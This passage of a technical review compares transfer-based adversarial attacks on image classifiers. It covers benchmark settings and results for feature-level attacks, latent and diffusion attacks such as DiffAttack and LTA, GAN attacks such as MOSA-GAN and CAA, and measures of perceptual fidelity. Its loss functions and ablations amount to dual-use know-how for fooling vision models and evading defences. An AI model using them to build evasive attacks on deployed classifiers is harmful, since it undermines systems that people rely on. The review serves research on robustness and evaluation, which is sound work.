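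The choice of layer may matter more. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the middle block again gave the best transfer, and they used it for all the attacks that need a single layer. The example in Wang, Guo and colleagues' own code for FIA also uses a middle layer, the last one in the third of VGG-16's five blocks. Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their published code, so their article alone doesn't show whether they ran FIA on a good layer.

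Zhao and colleagues chose their favourable settings for the layer and the number of steps after seeing how well the images transferred. A real attacker without access to the target would have to choose them using results from other models, so FIA's 61.8% is closer to what the attack can achieve than to what an attacker should expect.

### How much depends on the baseline

The remaining difference is which attack each benchmark adds the feature weights to. Zhao and colleagues add them to plain PGD, which leaves much room for improvement. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how much this choice matters by running the same methods on a weak and a strong baseline.

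They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. Each of ten models served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other nine. The weak baseline was I-FGSM. To find a strong one, they searched through combinations of existing techniques. The best combination adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

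| Feature weights | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the strong baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |

FIA and NAA both improve I-FGSM, and NAA has the best average of the methods in its group that work on every surrogate. On the strong baseline, NAA makes no difference on average, and FIA weakens the attack. This loss is small with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, where accuracy under attack rises from 35.7% to 38.2%, but large with some newer networks. NAA still helps with a few surrogates. It lowers accuracy by 4 points with Inception v3 and by 5 with MLP-Mixer.

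A likely reason is that feature weights and random transformations both reduce the influence of the surrogate's peculiarities, so whichever is applied second has less left to remove. FIA's fixed weights may also not suit an image that the attack keeps resizing and shifting.

Zhao and colleagues report that adding DIM or momentum leaves the ranking of the attacks largely unchanged. This is consistent with the table, because they compared attacks within one family. FIA can remain better than other feature-level attacks while losing its lead over an attack with no feature weights.

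The benefit of a robust surrogate also depends on the baseline attack. With I-FGSM, Li and colleagues found that replacing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one lowered the targets' accuracy from 87.8% to 47.5%, a larger gain than FIA's. With the strong baseline, the standard surrogate did better, lowering accuracy to 35.7% compared with 43.0% for the robust one. RFA2's advantage over FIA may therefore also shrink when the attacker uses several transformations.

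Li and colleagues ran a similar check on TAIG, the attack based on integrated gradients. They compared it with an ordinary attack that scaled the image and added noise in the same way, and used the same number of gradient calculations per step. The ordinary attack transferred better on average. This supports the suspicion, raised earlier by the near-identical scores of MIG and SIM, that most of these attacks' benefit comes from averaging over altered images.

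### What the benchmarks leave out

Wang and colleagues don't measure fidelity, so their ranking doesn't show how visible the perturbations from BFA, P2FA or OPS are. The common budget of 16/255 is a poor guide to fidelity, since SSIM in the older benchmark ranges from 0.537 to 0.751 under the same budget. Most of the newer attacks also build on MI-FGSM, which already has a PSNR near the minimum.

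Their tables give no running times either, although Wang and colleagues recommend that future work report them. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the strongest attacks' lead.

Zhao and colleagues measure fidelity but cover fewer of the relevant attacks. Of their 23 attacks, only FIA and NAA use an explanation signal to decide what to change. Their list includes no attack on attention maps and none based on integrated gradients, and it ends in 2023, before P2FA and OPS. Their tests are all untargeted except for one of three momentum attacks, the best of which averaged 9.4%. Neither benchmark includes JSMA, the SHAP attacks or the masked attacks, whose main purpose is to change less of the image.

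Both benchmarks depend heavily on ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which may favour FIA over NAA. In Li and colleagues' tests on I-FGSM, FIA was better than NAA only with ResNet-50 and VGG-19. NAA was better with the other eight surrogates, including all the transformers, and led by 11 points with ViT.

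## Searching inside image generators for less visible attacks

Most of the attacks described so far change pixel values directly and limit how far each value can move. Another group changes the code from which an image generator builds the picture. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so these changes tend to appear as a different texture or shade instead of as noise. Many of these attacks have no fixed limit on pixel changes and use other settings to control how much the image changes. Adjusting those settings shows how much transfer the attacker gives up for fidelity.

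### How DiffAttack works

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has two main parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a latent code and decodes the code back into an image. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the compression reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. A diffusion model creates new codes by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text description.

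Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which uses both parts:

1. Encode the image and run the denoising process backwards for 5 of its 20 steps, which gives a slightly noisy code.
2. Change the code, denoise it and decode it into an image.
3. Compute the loss, adjust the code to reduce it, and repeat for 30 iterations.

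The early denoising steps set the layout of a picture and the late ones add detail. DiffAttack reruns only the last five, so the layout mostly survives. The loss is

$$L = -10\,J(x^*, y) + 10{,}000\,\text{Var}(C) + 100\,\|S - S_0\|_2^2.$$

The first term pushes the surrogate classifier towards an error. The second uses an explanation signal from the diffusion model rather than the classifier. Cross-attention links each word of the description to positions in the image, so the attention map for "bananas" is bright where the bananas are. The attacker enters the name of the correct class and minimises the variance of its average map $C$, which spreads the attention evenly, much as A-SAGE's entropy term does. Chen and colleagues argue that the diffusion model can recognise objects, so misleading it amounts to attacking a second surrogate.

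The third term preserves the original content by penalising any difference between the self-attention maps of the altered code, $S$, and those of an unaltered copy, $S_0$. Self-attention links positions in the picture to one another, so these maps capture its structure.

### DiffAttack's results

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The table shows the accuracy of other classifiers on attacks made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, while S2I-FGSM alters its frequency spectrum. Both have a pixel budget of 16/255. NCF changes colours without a pixel budget.

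| Attack | VGG-19 | ViT-B | Average of ten models | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 57.8 | – |
| DI-FGSM | 21.2% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 85.3 | 0.143 |
| S2I-FGSM | 9.2% | 63.9% | 40.9% | 79.8 | 0.157 |
| NCF | 30.5% | 65.7% | 57.8% | 70.9 | 0.383 |
| DiffAttack | 24.4% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 62.6 | 0.137 |

The FID scores compare each set of images with ImageNet's validation set instead of with the originals, so even unaltered images score 57.8. DiffAttack raises that score by about 5 points, and S2I-FGSM raises it by 22.

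DiffAttack beats S2I-FGSM by less than 2 points on average. It is much stronger on the transformer but much weaker on VGG-19, a convolutional network.

In an ablation with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the cross-attention term, which supplies the explanation signal, contributed little. A plain pixel attack with a budget of 16/255 left the other models with an average accuracy of 74.5%. Moving the attack into the diffusion model lowered this to 70.0%, entering the class name lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the cross-attention term lowered it to 65.4%. The term therefore accounts for about 1 point of the 9-point drop in accuracy. The latent attack had no pixel budget, although its LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference from the original image, was lower than the pixel attack's (0.125 against 0.154).

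Fidelity depends most on how far the attacker runs the denoising process backwards. Without the self-attention term, LPIPS was 0.372 with ten steps and 0.142 with five. Adding the term at five steps reduced it only to 0.131.

Removing DiffAttack's structure controls makes the attack stronger and the images worse. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the other models' average accuracy fell from 38.2% to 25.5%, while LPIPS rose from 0.150 to 0.279 and FID from 63.9 to 96.2. Chen and colleagues removed the controls to allow a fairer comparison with combinations of pixel attacks, which also distort the image more. The best combination left accuracy at 26.2% with an LPIPS of 0.295, so DiffAttack's lead at similar distortion is less than one percentage point.

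Going deeper into the denoising process also takes more memory, because the attack has to store every intermediate state to compute the gradient. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by making each step exactly reversible, so the attack can reconstruct the states instead of storing them. They also restrict the change to the low-frequency part of the latent code, which carries broad shapes, and report that their attack transfers better and is less visible than earlier diffusion attacks.

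### The Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, keep Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and drop the diffusion process. Their attack, LTA, uses no text and no explanation signal. It encodes the image as $z_0$, then searches for a code $z$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(D(z)), y)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\; |D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big).$$

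Here $D$ is the decoder and $t$ is a random resize and crop. The attack averages the loss over four of these transformations at each of its 150 steps. The second term is a soft version of the pixel budget. It is zero while every value stays within $\epsilon$ of the original, and otherwise grows with the average excess.

This penalty is weak at the chosen weight of $\lambda = 10$. If every pixel value changed by 32 levels, double a budget of 16, the penalty would be 0.63. Halving the probability of the correct class raises the cross-entropy by 0.69, which outweighs that penalty. As this suggests, the budget hardly affected average success, which stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as $\epsilon$ rose from 4/255 to 32/255.

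LTA's images exceed the nominal budget of 16/255. A hard limit would guarantee a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, but the average was 22.26 dB with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.75 dB with VGG-16. These averages correspond to typical pixel changes of about 20/255 and 29/255. Shaar and colleagues chose a soft penalty because clipping the pixels and re-encoding the image would disturb the latent code. An attacker could still clip the finished image, but they report no test of this.

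The last component is latent smoothing. Every ten steps, the attack blurs the change to the code with a small Gaussian filter $G$:

$$z \leftarrow z_0 + G * (z - z_0)$$

The ablation used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates are averages over nine models. These apparently include ResNet-50, since the full attack's figure matches its nine-model average in the main results.

| Version | Success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
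|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 25.98 dB | 0.843 | 0.118 | 34.6 |
| Latent search | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 0.614 | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| Search and pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB | 0.624 | 0.363 | 119.9 |
| Search and random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 dB | 0.589 | 0.387 | 129.9 |
| Search and smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 0.767 | 0.204 | 85.0 |
| Search, transformations and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 dB | 0.739 | 0.237 | 97.7 |
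| Full LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

The autoencoder alone reduces fidelity considerably. Encoding and decoding an image without attacking it changes its values by about 13 levels on average (first row), and no attack setting can recover that loss.

Smoothing has the largest effect on the balance between transfer and fidelity. Adding it to the plain search lowers success by about 15 points, raises PSNR by 3 dB and nearly halves LPIPS. The random transformations, which Shaar and colleagues call the main driver of transfer, add only 1.3 points to the plain search, but 8.3 points once smoothing has weakened the attack.

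Success falls as the blur gets stronger. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a 3-by-3 filter leaves 98% of the weight on the central cell and hardly blurs at all, and success is 97.8%. At the default of 0.5, the centre keeps 62% of the weight and success is 89.9%. At 1.2, the centre keeps 17% and success is 82.3%, but the images have the best LPIPS and FID of the three settings.

Taking more steps also improves transfer but reduces image fidelity. As Shaar and colleagues increased the number of steps from 50 to 200, average transfer rose throughout, while LPIPS and FID gradually got worse.

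Pan and colleagues restrict the latent change to low frequencies partly to improve transfer, but smoothing, which also suppresses high frequencies, reduces LTA's transfer. The two findings may be compatible, because smoothing also shrinks the whole change, which could itself reduce transfer. A fair test would compare low-frequency and unrestricted changes of equal size.

### Comparing LTA with other attacks

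Shaar and colleagues also ran a user study in which eight participants saw images one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. The images included 50 unaltered ones and 50 from each of four attacks. The table combines the participants' answers with the results for ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack, and P2FA is a feature-level attack.

| Attack | Average success | ViT-B | PSNR | LPIPS | Judged original |
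|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 91.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 15.7% | 25.9 dB | 0.323 | 19.2% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 39.4% | 26.9 dB | 0.232 | 11.5% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 29.4% | 23.3 dB | 0.124 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 89.9% | 71.3% | 22.3 dB | 0.235 | 19.0% |

LTA's advantage is on transformers, as DiffAttack's was in its own tests. P2FA did slightly better than LTA on the four unseen convolutional networks. Shaar and colleagues attribute the gain on transformers to LTA's smooth, low-frequency changes. But LTA's mean squared error is nearly three times P2FA's, and they didn't test a pixel attack that was allowed to change images as much, so LTA's larger perturbation may explain part of the gain.

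The same caution applies to LTA's results against defences, because large changes, like smooth ones, are probably harder to remove. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA succeeded on 63.9% of images against DiffPure, the defence that adds noise and then removes it, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack and 21.9% for P2FA.

DiffAttack transfers much less well here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it left the transformer with an accuracy of 48.8%. The two teams used different images and possibly different model weights, which may explain the gap.

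Both latent attacks are slow. On the same graphics card, DiffAttack took 68 seconds per image and LTA took 38, compared with 23 for P2FA and half a second for GI-FGSM.

### Weighting two discriminators in MOSA-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Once trained, the generator produces an adversarial image in a single pass. Chen and colleagues suggest that GAN attacks leave more visible patterns because a single pass gives the generator no chance to refine its changes for each picture.

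For a master's dissertation, *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) trained GANs on pictures of ten dog breeds, already altered by four existing attacks. An early version fooled the classifiers on up to 91.21% of images, but its LPIPS was 0.53 to 0.66, and often only silhouettes and colours remained. A classifier that guesses at random among ten breeds is wrong 90% of the time, so destroying the pictures would achieve about the same success rate. Most of these pictures don't meet the usual definition of adversarial images, because a person can't see the original content either.

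Areia then built MOSA-GAN, which has two discriminators. One rewards realistic images, and the other rewards features of the attacked images. Their weights add up to 1 and directly set the balance between fidelity and fooling. These are averages over the four attacks, calculated from the detailed results, with FID on its usual scale:

| Weight on the adversarial discriminator | Fooling rate | FID | LPIPS |
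|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 23 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 28 | 0.21 |
| 0.35 (chosen setting) | 76% | 37 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 82% | 44 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 88% | 51 | 0.49 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.35 adds 42 points to the fooling rate and 0.10 to LPIPS. Raising it from 0.35 to 1 adds only 12 more points but nearly doubles LPIPS. A third of the images fool the classifiers even at a weight of 0, so ordinary distortion from the generator may account for some of the success at every weight.

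The dissertation's abstract reports a fooling rate of 89.63% for MOSA-GAN, with LPIPS and FID "as low as" 0.23 and 0.25. Areia divided the FID scores by 100, so the FID is 25 on the usual scale, where 0.25 would mean that the two sets of images were almost identical. Each of the three figures is the best result on its measure, so they probably don't describe the same images. Stronger perturbations generally raised the fooling rate and worsened both quality scores, so the highest fooling rate probably came with worse images than the abstract suggests.

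### Camouflage in CAA

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, also use a GAN, but they mainly try to hide the attack from software. Classifiers usually label their images correctly at first and misclassify them only after routine image processing. The standard version has a perturbation budget of 16/255. On robust models, average success after processing reached 96.3%.

Here too, better camouflage means a lower success rate. In one test without the camouflage stage, 92.8% of the processed images fooled the models, but only 7.2% received the correct label beforehand. Ten iterations of camouflage raised the share correctly labeled beforehand to 37.2% and lowered the success rate to 91.6%, and further iterations continued both trends. This camouflage doesn't make the change harder for people to see. Zou and colleagues found that the images scored about the same on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as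 those from other strong transfer attacks, and worse than those from attacks designed to be imperceptible.

### Natural-looking or close to the original

An image can look natural without being close to the original. Changing a blue car to red in a photo alters thousands of pixels by a large amount, but someone who never saw the original has no reason to be suspicious. Conversely, faint noise over a clear sky can look wrong even though it barely changes any pixel.

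In Shaar and colleagues' user study, participants accepted 57.0% of DiffAttack's images as unmodified but only 11.5% of P2FA's, even though P2FA's were closer to the originals by PSNR (26.9 dB against 23.3 dB). In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, DiffAttack changes a value by 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 214 levels. Removing the pixel budget doesn't guarantee a natural image, though. LTA has the lowest PSNR of the four attacks, and the study's participants accepted only 19.0% of its images. They also rejected DiffAttack's images five times as often as unaltered ones.

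Fazlija and colleagues count an altered image as an unrestricted adversarial example if people give it the same label as the original, the model misclassifies it, and it passes their rating test, which compares altered images with real ones from the same source. The definition does not use any measure of distance from the original. They chose not to require photorealism because many ImageNet pictures have low resolution and poor lighting. An altered image that keeps those flaws can pass the test.

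Some attacks have no original photograph. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) altered pictures that a GAN had generated. People gave the intended label to at least 98.7% of them and judged 70.8% to 74.3% to be real photographs, compared with 74.7% of the generator's unaltered pictures. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a text instruction. To keep the image true to the text, they limit its distance from the picture the diffusion model would have produced without the attack. PSNR or LPIPS could measure that distance, but there is no original photograph to compare the image with.

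Which goal matters depends on whether the viewer can also see the original image. Someone who can compare the two will notice a repainted car, while someone who sees only the altered version judges whether it looks plausible. Researchers testing such attacks therefore need people to judge the altered images both alone and beside the originals.

Researchers also need to check that an attack hasn't changed the correct label. Chen and colleagues found that NCF, the colour attack, was far more successful on a set of bird photographs than on ImageNet. Many of the bird species, such as the clay-colored sparrow and the black-throated sparrow, differ mainly in colour. A recoloured bird can look natural but no longer resemble its original species, so the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.
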